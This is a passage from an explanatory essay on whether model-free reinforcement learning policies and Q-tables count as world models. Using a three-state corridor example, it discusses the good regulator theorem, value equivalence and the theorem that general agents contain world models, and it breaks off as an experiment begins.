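# Do model-free policies count as world models? Policies, Q-functions and the limits of claims that capable agents must model their world

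## Policies, value functions and world models

Reinforcement learning is the part of machine learning in which agents learn by trial and error which actions bring the most reward. An agent is anything that takes in a situation and chooses an action, such as a chess program, a controller for a robot arm, or software that steers a character through a maze. Some agents have a component that predicts the results of possible actions, and they use it to plan. Researchers call that component a model of the environment or, more often now, a world model. Other agents have only a rule for acting, or a table of scores for actions, and their designers call them model-free.

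That label is now disputed. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves that any agent able to reach a wide enough range of multi-step goals must have learned a predictive model of its environment, whatever its design, and that an outsider can compute this model from the agent's choices alone. This seems odd if the agent is a list of actions. A corridor with three positions is enough to illustrate the few terms needed to understand the dispute.

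### The corridor

A state describes the situation at one moment in enough detail that knowing the earlier history would not improve predictions of what comes next. An action is something the agent can do in a given state. The transition function, usually written P(s′ | s, a), gives the probability of reaching each possible next state s′ after taking action a in state s.

The corridor has two ordinary states, A and B, and a goal, G, where the episode ends. There are two actions. "Right" moves the agent from A to B and from B to G. "Left" moves it from B to A, and leaves it in place at A, where there is a wall. These outcomes are certain, so every probability in the transition function is 0 or 1. On a slippery floor, "right" might work only eight times in ten, so that P(B | A, right) = 0.8 and P(A | A, right) = 0.2. Much of the theory concerns uncertain transitions like these, but the calculations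 are easier when outcomes are certain.

The corridor has no goals or rewards so far. Richens and colleagues define their environments in the same way, as states, actions and a transition function, and add goals separately. A world model, in the sense most researchers use, is a model of the environment without the goals or rewards.

### Reward, discount and policy

A reward is a number the agent receives with each move. In the corridor, the reward is 1 for entering G and 0 for every other move. The discount factor γ makes later rewards count for less. The next reward counts in full, the one after it is multiplied by γ, the one after that by γ squared, and so on. Here γ is 0.9. An agent that starts at A and goes right twice receives 0 and then 1, worth 0.9 in total. If it bumps into the wall first and then goes right twice, the total is 0.81, because each extra step reduces the value by 10%.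 If γ were 0, only the next reward would count, and an agent at A would have no reason to move toward G.

A policy is a rule that gives an action for each state. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (Zhu, 2026) uses a broader definition, in which the policy takes the task and the full history of the agent's observations and actions, and returns a probability for each action. The history matters when the agent cannot see the full state or does not know which environment it is in. The task matters when one agent has to do many tasks. An agent whose policy takes a goal as an input is called a goal-conditioned agent. In the corridor, the policy needs neither the history nor the task as an input, because the agent can see its position and there is only one goal.

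A policy can involve a great deal of computation, such as a search through thousands of possible continuations, or none at all. A lookup-table policy, for example, lists an action for each input. For the corridor, the whole list might be "at A, go right; at B, go right."

### Deriving the Q-table

The value of a state under some policy is the discounted reward the agent can expect if it starts there and follows that policy. A Q-function is slightly finer. It gives the expected discounted reward of taking a particular action in a state, good or bad, and following the policy from then on. The version for the best possible policy has the name Q*, and it obeys an equation due to the mathematician Richard Bellman:

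Q*(s, a) = Σ P(s′ | s, a) × [ r(s′) + γ × max Q*(s′, a′) ]

The sum runs over the possible next states s′, r(s′) is the reward for arriving in s′, and the maximum runs over the actions a′ available there. An action's value is its immediate reward plus the discounted value of the best next action. When every move has one certain outcome, the sum has a single term, and the corridor can be solved by hand, working backwards from the goal.

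Going right from B enters G, gives a reward of 1 and ends the episode, so Q*(B, right) = 1. This is the best value at B, since any other route reaches the same reward later. Going right from A gives no reward and leads to B, so Q*(A, right) = 0 + 0.9 × 1 = 0.9, which is the best value at A. Going left from either state gives no reward and leads to A, so both "left" moves have a value of 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81.

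| State | Action | Next state | Reward | Q* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | right | B | 0 | 0.9 |
| A | left | A | 0 | 0.81 |
| B | right | G | 1 | 1 |
| B | left | A | 0 | 0.81 |

The optimal policy takes the action with the larger Q* in each state, which is "right" everywhere. An agent that has only the last column of the table, with its state and action labels, can act optimally by comparing the two values for its current state, without using the "Next state" column.

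The optimal values show how far each state is from the goal. Letcher, Fellows and colleagues (2026) point out in *Inverting the Bellman Equation* that in a maze with deterministic moves and a single goal, a state's optimal value is the discount factor raised to the power of its distance from the goal. In the corridor the exponent is one lower, because the reward for entering G is not discounted.

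A Q-function is always defined for a particular policy, and a different policy can give different values in the same corridor. Suppose the policy is "left everywhere". An agent that goes right from A and then follows this policy reaches B, turns back and stays at the wall forever, so the value of (A, right) drops from 0.9 to 0. Only (B, right) keeps its value of 1, because that move ends the episode before the policy is applied.

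An agent that has only state values needs at least one step of the transition function to choose an action. For example, knowing that state A is worth 0.9 and state B is worth 1 doesn't help it choose a move unless it also knows which move leads to B. A Q-table removes this need by scoring actions instead of states, with the one-step transition already accounted for in each stored value.

### Learning with and without a model

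In most cases of interest, the agent does not know the transition function and has to learn from experience. Model-free learning adjusts a policy or a value function directly, while model-based learning estimates a transition function, or takes one as given, and plans with it. Both approaches aim for good decisions, and Zhu distinguishes them by whether and how the agent explicitly learns and uses a model of the environment.

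Q-learning, the classic model-free method, shows how this works. The learner begins with a table of zeros. After each move, it resets the entry for that move to the reward it got plus 0.9 times the best entry at the state it reached. (On a slippery floor it would shift the entry only part of the way, so that the entry averages over the possible outcomes.) Suppose it starts at A and goes right. The entries at B are still zero, so the entry for (A, right) stays at 0. It goes right again and enters G, and the entry for (B, right) becomes 1. In a second episode it goes right from A, and the entry for (A, right) becomes 0.9. It then tries left at B and left at A, and both of those entries become 0.81, so the whole table is correct after five moves.

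The learner saw the next state at each of those five moves, but used it only to look up a number and then discarded it. A model-based learner watching the same moves could have recorded the next states and rewards instead. Since the five moves cover all four combinations of state and action, it would have filled in both of those columns, and could then compute Q* from them by the same arithmetic as above, without taking another step.

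The two learners behave identically in the corridor as described, but they differ when the rewards change. Suppose every arrival at A now gives a reward of 1 and entering G gives nothing. Once the model-based learner knows the new rewards, it recomputes the best plan, which is to stay at A by going left forever, for a total discounted reward of 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + ... = 10. It switches to "left" in both states at once. The model-free learner's Q-table still has larger values for "right", so it has to gather more experience in the corridor until those values are corrected. Letcher and colleagues describe this as a general weakness of model-free agents, whose policies and value functions are tied to particular rewards and are hard to reuse on new tasks without more data.

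There are good reasons for an agent to do without a world model. Accurate models of complicated environments are hard to learn, and an agent that plans with a bad model plans badly. Richens and colleagues trace the case against models to the roboticist Rodney Brooks, who argued in 1991 that the world is its own best model and that intelligent behaviour can come from agents that repeatedly perceive and act, with no explicit representation in between. They grant that the success of model-free agents across a wide range of tasks has largely proved him right, but they also cite growing evidence that some of these agents learn implicit models anyway.

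### What would count as a model

"Model-free" describes how an engineer built and trained a system, not what the finished system contains. Zhu calls the meaning of "world model" surprisingly ambiguous, since researchers apply it to learned simulators, video generators and systems that predict observations and actions together, and adds that one can view even an action policy as implicitly containing a model of the world. Zhu's own definition is broad, covering any learned representation of an environment's structure, state or dynamics that supports understanding, prediction or decisions. Richens and colleagues define a world model more narrowly, as an approximation of the transition function with a bounded error, so that every estimated probability lies within some stated distance ε of the true one. They set aside a looser usage in which a representation of the current state alone is enough.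 In the corridor, a world model in their sense would have to reproduce the "Next state" column, or something close to it. A model that put probability 0.95 on reaching B when the agent goes right from A, and 0.05 on staying put, would be off by 0.05 on that row.

Three very simple agents make the disagreement concrete. One has the lookup-table policy, "right" at A and "right" at B. Another has the four Q* values. The last is a myopic agent, competent only at goals that the state following its first action settles. With the goal "be at B after the next move" this agent, standing at A, goes right; with the goal "be at A after the next move" it goes left; with the goal "get to G eventually", which no single move from A can achieve, it may do anything. Does any of these agents contain a small model of the corridor, or do they contain none? People who answer differently are mostly applying different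 tests:

- Is it enough to act well? An object passes if it holds the information needed to choose good actions on the tasks in question. A near relative of this idea is value equivalence, which accepts a model as long as it gives the right values for a stated set of policies.
- Can the transition function be recovered from it? Here it is enough that someone could compute the transition function, exactly or within a known error, from the agent's policy or values, as Richens and colleagues do in their proof.
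- Does the agent use it to predict? To pass, the agent itself must produce expectations about the next state, and its choices must depend on them.

Whether a policy counts as a world model matters because Richens and colleagues conclude from their theorem that there is "no model-free path to general agents", and readers may draw similar conclusions about capable AI from other selection theorems (results of the form "any agent that performs this well on these tasks must have this internal structure"). If a list of actions such as "right, right" counts as a world model, these conclusions rule out almost nothing. If it doesn't, what they rule out depends on which agents and tasks the proofs cover.

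## The view that a policy is a minimal model

If a model is anything that holds enough information to act well, then the list "right, right" is a very small model of the corridor. There is a serious case for this view. It begins with a 1970 theorem about control systems, and most of its support comes from recent work on how much of an environment a planning agent needs to represent.

### The good regulator theorem

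Engineers who designed a controller for a system such as the traffic around an airport often began by building a model of that system, but they regarded this as one method among several. In *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model*, Conant and Ashby (1970), who worked in cybernetics (the study of control and feedback in machines and animals), thought they could prove that a model was necessary.

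In Conant and Ashby's set-up, a system S can be in any of several states, each with a fixed probability. A regulator R responds with one of several actions, and a fixed function ψ determines the outcome, Z = ψ(R, S). In their airport example, S would include the aircraft's positions and remaining fuel, and R would be whatever the control tower does. In another example, a hunter fires at a passing pheasant. S covers the bird and the gun, R covers the hunter's brain, and a good outcome is a hit. Conant and Ashby describe a regulator by the probability with which it takes each action in each state, and a policy in reinforcement learning has the same form.

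To measure success, they considered checking whether the outcome falls within some set of good outcomes, but chose entropy, H(Z) = −Σ p(z) log p(z), which measures how spread out the outcomes are. Entropy is 0 if the outcome is always the same, and 1 bit if there are two equally likely outcomes (with logarithms to base 2). A regulator is optimal when no other regulator would make H(Z) smaller.

The proof is by contradiction. Suppose that in some state an optimal regulator sometimes takes an action that leads to outcome z1 and sometimes one that leads to z2. One of these outcomes is at least as likely overall as the other. Shifting probability towards it makes the distribution of outcomes more lopsided, which always lowers the entropy, so the regulator was not optimal. An optimal regulator can therefore choose at random only between actions that lead to the same outcome, and removing that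 randomness does not change the outcome. *A Straightforward Explanation of the Good Regulator Theorem*, a post on the forum LessWrong, gives an example with three equally likely system states. A regulator that tosses a coin in one of them gets its usual outcome five times in six, so the entropy is about 0.65 bits. Without the coin toss it gets the same outcome every time, and the entropy is 0.

The remaining regulator takes exactly one action in each state, so it is a mapping h from states to actions. The theorem is that the simplest optimal regulator has this form. Conant and Ashby call it a model because its actions are "merely the system's actions as seen through a mapping h". A subway map, one of their examples, maps each station to a dot and omits almost everything else about the city. In the same way, the corridor's policy maps both A and B to "right".

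Conant and Ashby knew that the word "model" could mean many things. They listed a table-top replica of Chartres cathedral, a model of Switzerland with exaggerated mountains, and a subway map that gets only the connections right, and found no natural limit to what counts as a model. They acknowledged that almost any claim like theirs could be made true by adjusting the definitions, but they believed that their own definition picked out a case worth stating. From it they concluded that the brain must model its environment.

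### What the theorem establishes

The theorem is weaker than its title suggests, because it judges a regulator by the entropy of the outcome, and a predictable outcome can still be a bad one. Suppose an agent in the corridor starts at A or B with equal probability and makes one move, and the outcome is its final position. Going left always leads to A, so the entropy is 0. Going right leads to B half the time and to G half the time, so the entropy is 1 bit. The best regulator by Conant and Ashby's measure therefore always goes left and never reaches the goal. Replacing entropy with expected reward fixes this. In any problem like the corridor, with finitely many states and actions, at least one of the best policies simply maps each state to an action.

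Conant and Ashby's claim about models is harder to fix. Wentworth (2021), in *Fixing the Good Regulator Theorem*, notes that the proof lets the regulator read the system's state directly, so a regulator that merely outputs whatever it reads would count as a model. On his reading, Conant and Ashby prove that an optimal regulator without needless randomness behaves like one that first works out the system's state and then chooses an action from it, though the regulator may not actually do this. He then repairs the theorem by adding conditions under which an agent has to store a summary of its environment. According to *Good Regulator Theorem* (2021), a note on what the result means for AI, Conant and Ashby's "model" is what reinforcement learning researchers call a policy, so model-free learning is model-based in Conant and Ashby's sense.

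The theorem is a poor argument for the inclusive view because it assumes what the view has to show. Conant and Ashby prove that a best regulator can be a mapping from states to actions, but they call such a mapping a model by definition.

### Models judged by the decisions they serve

A better argument starts from what an agent would use a model for. Reinforcement learning researchers used to train models to predict the next state as accurately as possible, and only then plan with them. In *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2020) object that an agent has limited capacity and that much of what such a model predicts doesn't affect any decision. They propose judging a model only by the calculations it will be used for.

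In planning, the basic calculation is the Bellman update. Take any function v that assigns a number to each state, and any policy π. The update of v under π is

(T_π v)(s) = Σ π(a | s) × [ r(s, a) + γ × Σ P(s′ | s, a) × v(s′) ]

where the outer sum runs over actions and the inner one over next states. In words, it is the reward for one step plus the discounted v of wherever that step leads. Repeating the update always leads to the value of the policy, whatever numbers v had at the start. For "right everywhere" in the corridor, starting from 0 in every state, the first update gives 0 at A and 1 at B. The second gives 0.9 and 1, and further updates change nothing.

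For Grimm and colleagues a model is a pair, a reward function r̃ and a transition function P̃, where the tilde marks the model's version of something in the environment. Given a set of policies Π and a set of functions V, a model is value-equivalent to the environment if

T̃_π v = T_π v for every π in Π and every v in V.

An agent that plans using only those policies and functions gets the same results from the model as from the true environment. Adding policies or functions makes the condition harder to meet, and with all policies and all functions, only the true environment meets it. In the corridor, which has three positions and two actions, a model must have the true transition function if it has the right rewards and gives the right updates for "always left" and "always right" on only three independent functions.

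Grimm and colleagues also tested the idea on two small grid problems and on the task of balancing a pole on a cart. They compared models trained for value equivalence with models trained to predict next states, and limited the capacity of both. The value-equivalent models generally led to better policies, and the advantage was largest on the grid problems when the models had to be very small.

The original definition still asks for more than good decisions require. Suppose that a lamp in the corridor flickers at random and affects nothing else. One possible function v is 1 when the lamp is on and 0 when it is off, so a model that has to get every update right must predict the lamp. Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2021), in *Proper Value Equivalence*, relax this demand by looking only at the final values of policies. A model is properly value-equivalent for a set of policies Π if

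ṽ_π = v_π for every π in Π,

that is, if each policy in the set is worth the same in the model as in the environment. If every policy in the set ignores the lamp, none of their values depends on it, and the model can have the lamp do anything. (A policy that goes right only when the lamp is on is worth more at B with the lamp on than with it off, so a set that includes this policy still limits what the model can have the lamp do.) Grimm and colleagues prove that planning in a model that passes this test for all deterministic policies (those that never choose at random) yields a policy that is optimal in the real environment too. They also argue that no single policy can safely drop out of the set, because it might be the only optimal one. In *Approximate Value Equivalence* (Grimm, Barreto and Singh, 2022) they allow for errors. If a model's values are off by at most ε for every policy, the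 plan that it yields falls short of the best by at most 2ε.

MuZero is a practical example of these definitions. This DeepMind program learned to play chess, Go, shogi and Atari games by planning with a learned model. Researchers class it as model-based, although its designers trained the model to be accurate about values and did not require it to predict the next state of the board. Grimm and colleagues show that, under mild assumptions, this training can be understood as reducing an upper bound on the error in proper value equivalence.

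This is the best argument for the inclusive view. If a model is good or bad only relative to a set of decisions, then models lie on a scale according to how many decisions they serve. A full transition function, which serves every policy and every reward, is at the top. MuZero's model is somewhere below, and nobody hesitates to call it a model. A Q-table or a stored policy, which serves just one task, is at the bottom. Grimm and colleagues never claim that a policy is a model, and their models always have a transition function, at least in form. But their definitions don't set a point on the scale below which something is no longer a model.

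### A corridor in which nothing moves

Bellman's equation and the corridor's Q-table are enough to work out exactly what lies at the bottom of the scale. The derivation below does not come from Grimm and colleagues or any other source.

Write V*(s) for the larger of the two Q* values at s, so that V*(A) = 0.9 and V*(B) = 1. Choose any transition function P̃ at all, however false, and define a reward to go with it:

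r̃(s, a) = Q*(s, a) − 0.9 × Σ P̃(s′ | s, a) × V*(s′)

Moving the last term to the other side gives

Q*(s, a) = r̃(s, a) + 0.9 × Σ P̃(s′ | s, a) × V*(s′)

which is Bellman's equation for the best policy in an invented environment with reward r̃ and transitions P̃. When the discount factor is below 1 this equation has only one solution. An agent that plans perfectly in the invented environment therefore arrives at the true Q* values and at the true optimal policy.

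Suppose, for instance, that every action leaves the agent where it is. At A, going right then gets a reward of 0.9 − 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.09, and going left gets 0.81 − 0.81 = 0. At B, going right gets 1 − 0.9 = 0.1, and going left gets 0.81 − 0.9 = −0.09. The best choice at A is to go right forever and collect 0.09 each time, which adds up to 0.09 / (1 − 0.9) = 0.9. The best choice at B is also to go right forever, for a total of 1. Planning in this model therefore gives the correct policy and values, although the agent never moves and there is no goal to reach.

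Other transition functions do equally well, as long as the reward changes with them:

| Transition function in the model | r̃(A, right) | r̃(A, left) | r̃(B, right) | r̃(B, left) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every action leaves the state unchanged | 0.09 | 0 | 0.1 | −0.09 |
| Every action leads to A | 0.09 | 0 | 0.19 | 0 |
| The true corridor | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

With the true transitions, the formula gives back the true reward. With any others, the reward makes up for the error. (This works only because the reward is free to vary. If one knows the true reward, the Q-values put real constraints on the transitions.)

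The motionless model meets Grimm and colleagues' original definition if V* is the only function in the set. It then gives the right Bellman update for every policy, because the update of V* under any policy is an average of Q* values. If the set also contains the function that is 0 everywhere, the model fails, because updating that function gives only the immediate rewards, which the model gets wrong. For the policy "right everywhere", the first update from 0 gives 0.09 and 0.1 instead of 0 and 1, and the second gives 0.171 and 0.19. The values approach the correct 0.9 and 1 only after many more updates.

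Under the later definition, what matters is which policies the model values correctly. The corridor has four deterministic policies:

| Policy | True value at A | True value at B | Motionless model, at A | Motionless model, at B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right at A, right at B | 0.9 | 1 | 0.9 | 1 |
| Left at A, right at B | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Left at A, left at B | 0 | 0 | 0 | −0.9 |
| Right at A, left at B | 0 | 0 | 0.9 | −0.9 |

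The model is properly value-equivalent for the optimal policy and, by coincidence, for one other policy. For "left everywhere", it gives B a value of −0.9, but the true value is 0. In the true environment, an agent that goes left from B ends up against the wall at A and gets no reward, whereas in the model it stays at B and gets a reward of −0.09 on every move forever.

A model can match the optimal policy's values and still be useless for planning. If going left earned a reward of 1 in both states of the motionless model, "right everywhere" would keep its correct values of 0.9 and 1, but a planner would choose to go left forever for a discounted total of 10. This is why Grimm and colleagues' condition covers so many policies. The original motionless model avoids this problem because its rewards are built from the correct Q* value of every action, including the bad ones.

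Constructing r̃ requires knowing Q* first, so planning in the model can only return information that was used to build it. The model also does not transfer to other tasks. For example, under the earlier change of reward, each arrival at A is worth 1 and entering G is worth nothing. An agent that combined this new reward with the motionless transitions would calculate that both actions are worth 10 at A and 0 at B. Unlike the model-based learner, it would have no reason to leave B.

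One can also build a model from a lookup-table policy without values by giving a reward of 1 for the action in the table and 0 for any other, and choosing any transition function. An agent that follows the table gets the maximum reward on every move, so the policy is optimal in this environment, though the environment's values are wrong. This cruder model and the motionless one are degenerate models, meaning they have the form of a model but contain only a stored value table or policy.

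Someone who holds the inclusive view can accept all of this. A subway map is no use to a pedestrian, but it is still a map. Likewise, the motionless model is right about the one task it serves and wrong about nearly everything else, as one would expect of a minimal model. I find the analogy only partly convincing, because a subway map lets a traveller plan trips that its designer never thought of, and the motionless model has no such use. Its transition function can be swapped for any other without loss, so that function stores none of the agent's knowledge.

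### The constant-policy objection

The corridor is also the most awkward case for the inclusive view. Its best policy is "right" at both A and B, so Conant and Ashby's mapping h sends every state to the same action. Someone who watched only the actions would learn nothing about where the agent was, and the agent could follow the policy with its sensors switched off. *A Straightforward Explanation of the Good Regulator Theorem* grants that a regulator's actions can carry information about the system when different states lead to different actions, but says it is not sensible to call a constant regulator a model.

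The usual reply is that an easy task needs only a trivial model. An agent that should go right from everywhere has nothing to keep track of. A harder task requires a policy that contains more. Suppose the goal lies between A and B instead of at the end, so the agent must go right from A and left from B. Its action now reveals its position. If both starting positions are equally likely, the policy carries 1 bit of information about the state, compared with 0 in the easier task. For a policy that never chooses at random, this quantity equals the entropy of its actions. In a large maze, the agent would need to take many different actions in many different places.

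That reply is reasonable, but on that view the amount of "model" in a policy depends on how one describes the actions. If there is a lamp at the goal and the agent's only useful action is "step towards the light", the best policy is again constant and carries 0 bits, although the corridor and the goal haven't changed. The agent's light sensor and motors now supply the direction that the list of actions used to supply.

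Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, make the reply precise. They describe an agent as a machine with internal states. Its current state determines its action, and the sensor reading that follows determines its next state. An observer decides which combinations of agent state and environment state count as success. The agent is a good regulator if there is at least one group of successful combinations that the agent and its environment never leave once they enter it. For each internal state of the agent, the observer can list the environment states that occur with it in this group and treat the list as the agent's belief in that state. Virgo and colleagues prove that the agent and environment never leave the group exactly when these beliefs update consistently, meaning that each new belief includes every environment state that the old belief,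 the action and the sensor reading leave possible. An observer can therefore interpret any good regulator as having a model of its environment, even if the regulator doesn't meet Conant and Ashby's condition of being simple.

The theorem also covers constant policies. Suppose an agent in the original corridor always goes right, has one internal state and no sensors, and succeeds if it is never at A. If it starts at B, it moves to G and, we assume, stays there, so the group consists of B and G. The observer can credit the agent with the belief "I am at B or G", which is true and never changes. Virgo and colleagues give the example of a doorstop, which satisfies the theorem by holding a door open, although it has no internal states to speak of and never updates anything. They call its model trivial and say that it is not necessarily a good idea to take this interpretation seriously. Their example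 at the other extreme is a detective who rules out suspects one by one and whose beliefs change with every clue.

This answers the objection but attributes very little to the agent. The observer supplies the model in the interpretation, which is the environment's own dynamics, and the doorstop adds only the fact that it stays where it is. Virgo and colleagues acknowledge that a model in their sense belongs to the observer as much as to the system, and they offer no measure of how far a model is from trivial. They also reject Conant and Ashby's practical lesson that designers of regulators should always begin by building a model. Because the theorem holds even for doorstops, engineers can't use it as a reason to prefer an agent that plans with a transition function over one that reads its actions from a list.

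## The view that a model must predict the next state

Richens and colleagues require a world model to approximate the transition function. The doorstop and the list "right, right" predict nothing, so neither counts as one. The motionless corridor also fails this test, even though it led to perfect decisions. It gives probability 0 to reaching B when the agent goes right from A, and the true probability is 1, which is the largest possible error.

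Richens and colleagues raise the constant-policy objection against Conant and Ashby too, and do not count a deterministic policy as "meaningful evidence" of a model. They make a similar point about representation theorems. These results from decision theory, the best known of which is Leonard Savage's, show that anyone whose choices satisfy certain axioms behaves as if they were maximising expected utility under some set of beliefs. But an observer may be able to assign beliefs and a utility function even to an agent that acts at random, which takes no knowledge of the environment. The strict view therefore requires the agent's probabilities to be accurate about the actual environment, not just consistent with its choices.

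In the conference version of the paper, published under the slightly different title *General agents need world models*, Richens, Everitt and Abel (2025) claim that an agent's model has to become more accurate as the agent improves or its goals become more complex.

### Goals made of many steps

Planning derives a policy from an environment and a goal. Inverse reinforcement learning infers the goal from the environment and the policy. Richens and colleagues infer the environment from the goal and the policy.

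An agent in the corridor whose only goal is to reach G goes right whether the floor is dry or slippery, so we can't tell from its actions how slippery the floor is. Richens and colleagues therefore consider agents that accept many goals, and look at how an agent's choices change when the goal does.

They build these goals out of sub-goals. A sub-goal specifies a set of acceptable states or actions and when the agent must reach it: now, at the next step, or eventually, with no deadline. A sequential goal is a list of sub-goals that the agent must meet in order, and a composite goal is a set of sequences, of which the agent must complete any one. In one of their examples, a robot must clean the kitchen and the living room, in either order, and then return to its charger. Each of the two possible sequences has three sub-goals, so the goal has depth 3, the length of its longest sequence. The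 agent gets one attempt at a "next" sub-goal. If the robot has to enter the kitchen and turn on the dishwasher at the next step and does something else, it has failed that sequence for good.

No realistic agent achieves every such goal as well as possible. Richens and colleagues therefore define a bounded agent by two numbers, a maximum depth and a failure rate δ. For every goal up to that depth, and from every starting state, the agent must satisfy

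P(the agent achieves the goal) ≥ (1 − δ) × (the highest probability that any policy could reach)

Under this regret bound, if the best policy would succeed 40% of the time and δ is 0.1, the agent has to succeed at least 36% of the time. An agent with δ = 0 is optimal, and any agent meets the bound when δ = 1. The bound is relative to the best policy, so an agent can meet it on a goal that even the best policy rarely achieves.

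The environment must have finitely many states, at least two actions and fixed transition probabilities, and the agent must be able to get from any state to any other. The agent sees the full state, its policy can depend on the history as well as the goal, and it never chooses at random. The corridor doesn't meet these conditions because nothing leads out of G. Letting either action take the agent from G back to A fixes this.

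### Reading a probability off the agent's choices

Now suppose the floor at A is so slippery that going right gets the agent to B with probability 0.3 and otherwise leaves it at A. An outsider wants to find this probability but can only give the agent goals and watch what it does.

The outsider starts the agent at G and gives it a goal with two alternatives. In both, the agent has to go right from A ten times, returning to A in between, and each arrival at B counts as a success. The alternatives are:

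- go right now, and then have at most k successes in the ten tries;
- go left now, and then have more than k successes in the ten tries.

Either first move takes the agent from G to A, so all it does is commit the agent to one alternative. The agent then just keeps returning to A and trying again. In a larger environment the way back might be long and uncertain, but Richens and colleagues prove that some policy always gets back with probability 1. Because the sub-goals have no deadline, the length of the trip doesn't matter and the rest of the environment drops out of the calculation. The best possible chance of achieving each alternative depends only on X, the number of successes in n independent tries, which has a binomial distribution:

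P(X = r) = n! / (r! (n − r)!) × p^r × (1 − p)^(n − r)

For n = 10 and p = 0.3, the two alternatives have these chances:

| k | At most k successes | More than k successes | Better first move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.028 | 0.972 | left |
| 1 | 0.149 | 0.851 | left |
| 2 | 0.383 | 0.617 | left |
| 3 | 0.650 | 0.350 | right |
| 4 | 0.850 | 0.150 | right |
| 5 | 0.953 | 0.047 | right |

An optimal agent goes left when k is 0, 1 or 2 and goes right from k = 3 onwards. It switches at the median of the distribution, the smallest k for which "at most k" has a chance of at least one half. The median of a binomial distribution is never more than 1 away from its mean, np, so dividing the switching point by n gives p to within 1/n. Here the estimate is 3/10 = 0.3, which happens to be exactly right. (The algorithm that Richens and colleagues write out subtracts one half from the switching point before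 dividing, which gives 0.25.)

The answer is exact only by luck. Any true probability p between about 0.26 and 0.355 would make an optimal agent switch at k = 3, so the outsider learns only that p lies in this range. More tries would narrow the range.

Each try takes two sub-goals, one for going right from A and one for where the agent lands, and the opening move takes one more. So n tries need a goal of depth 2n + 1, and ten tries need depth 21. If N is the depth of the goals and P̂ the estimate, Theorem 1 is

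|P̂ − p| ≤ √( 2p(1 − p) / ((N − 1)(1 − δ)) )

For an optimal agent with N = 21 and p = 0.3, the bound is the square root of 0.42/20, or about 0.145. This is much wider than the range the outsider can work out, because the proof uses Chebyshev's inequality, which holds for any distribution with the same mean and variance. Richens and colleagues also give a sharper estimate for small δ and many tries, in which the error shrinks as δ/√n + 1/n.

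An agent that falls a third short of the best possible performance still switches in the same place as an optimal one. An agent with failure rate δ can go right only if the chance of "at most k" is at least (1 − δ) times the chance of "more than k". At k = 2 the ratio of these chances is 0.383/0.617, or 0.62, so an agent whose δ is below 0.38 has to go left. At k = 3, an agent has to go right unless its δ is at least 0.46. With δ = 0.5, an agent might switch at 2, 3 or 4, and the estimate could be anything from 0.2 to 0.4. Guaranteeing a precise estimate requires deep goals. If p is 0.5 and δ is 0.2, Theorem 1 guarantees an error of at most 0.05 only at depth 251 or more.

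Transitions that always happen or never happen are the easiest to recover. For these, one of the alternatives is impossible at every k, so an agent with any δ below 1 must choose the other, and the estimate is exact. On a dry floor, even an agent that was 99% worse than the best one would reveal the corridor's whole "Next state" column.

Rare events are harder to detect from the agent's choices. If going right from A worked only one time in twenty, the chance of no successes in ten tries would be about 0.6. An optimal agent would go right even at k = 0, and the outsider would estimate the probability as 0. The outsider would need goals with at least fourteen tries, and so a depth of 29, to learn from the agent's choices that success was possible at all. The error is only 0.05, but a model that leaves out a 5% chance of disaster could lead to bad decisions.

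The outsider can fill in the whole transition function by repeating the procedure for other states, actions and next states, and can ask fewer questions by using a binary search over k. The procedure is the same for every agent and environment, which partly answers the worry that the observer supplies the model. Researchers who look for world models inside neural networks often train a smaller model, called a probe, to read the state of the world off the network's internal activations, which can leave it unclear whether the knowledge is in the network or in the probe. Richens and colleagues train no probe and need no access to activations.

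The outsider has to assume that the agent is competent. If an agent planned perfectly but with a false estimate of 0.8 for going right from A, it would switch at k = 8, and the outsider would recover 0.8. Richens and colleagues acknowledge that when an agent is competent only according to its own model, their method returns that model, whether or not it is true. In Theorem 1, the recovered model is accurate because the agent succeeds in the real environment.

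### How demanding the regret bound is

The theorem assumes that the regret bound holds for every goal up to a given depth. In *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, Cifuentes (2026) extends the result and points out that the number of goals grows doubly exponentially with depth. By his formula, even the corridor, with three positions and two actions, has roughly 2^4096 goals of depth 2.

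The proof needs only a tiny fraction of these. Richens and colleagues say that it uses n composite goals, which they describe as simple, and that other small sets would probably work too. The goals are easy to explain but long when written out. The corridor goal above is a choice among 1,024 sequences of 21 sub-goals, one for each possible order of successes and failures in ten tries. An agent that handles such goals reliably is already remarkable, and it also has unlimited time. Cifuentes notes of his own extension that the goals carry no penalty for slowness, and that the result might fail if they did.

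In *World Models in Pieces*, Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026) consider deterministic agents that choose their actions from the current state and the goal. They prove that if such an agent is less than optimal, then for any uniform regret bound δ strictly between 0 and 1, there is a goal at some depth on which the agent breaks the bound. Roughly, this is because shortfalls multiply. An agent that does 1% worse than the best policy on one sub-goal, and has to repeat it a hundred times without failing, has only about 37% of the best policy's chance of success.

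This doesn't contradict Theorem 1, which is about a fixed depth. But it makes it harder to use the theorem to argue that very capable agents have very accurate models. As depth increases, the guaranteed accuracy improves but the regret bound becomes harder to satisfy. For real agents, the useful range of depths lies somewhere in the middle, and we can't determine where from the theorem.

Lu and colleagues respond by examining one transition at a time. They use goals whose best achievable success depends on a single transition probability, and ask the agent to choose between exactly r successes and exactly r + 1. If the agent meets the regret bound on these goals, with δ below one half, the error for that transition is at most

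1 / (2(n + 1)(1 − 2δ)) + δ p(1 − p) / (1 − 2δ)

For an optimal agent and ten tries, this is about 0.045, less than a third of the 0.145 from Theorem 1. The result holds even if the agent performs very badly elsewhere. However, their procedure requires the true transition probability, or a good estimate of it, to decide which transitions to certify, so it can be used to audit an agent in a known environment but not to discover an unknown one. They also prove that when an agent fails the bound on a set of goals, one can construct a false environment in which the same behaviour would satisfy it. An outsider who wrongly assumed that the agent was competent could end up with a model that explains the behaviour but misdescribes the world.

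### An experiment on agents that plan

Richens and colleagues tested the method in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions, where each action in each state had at most five possible outcomes. They trained the agents on between 500 and 10,000 moves of experience, collected by acting at random, with ten agents at each setting.

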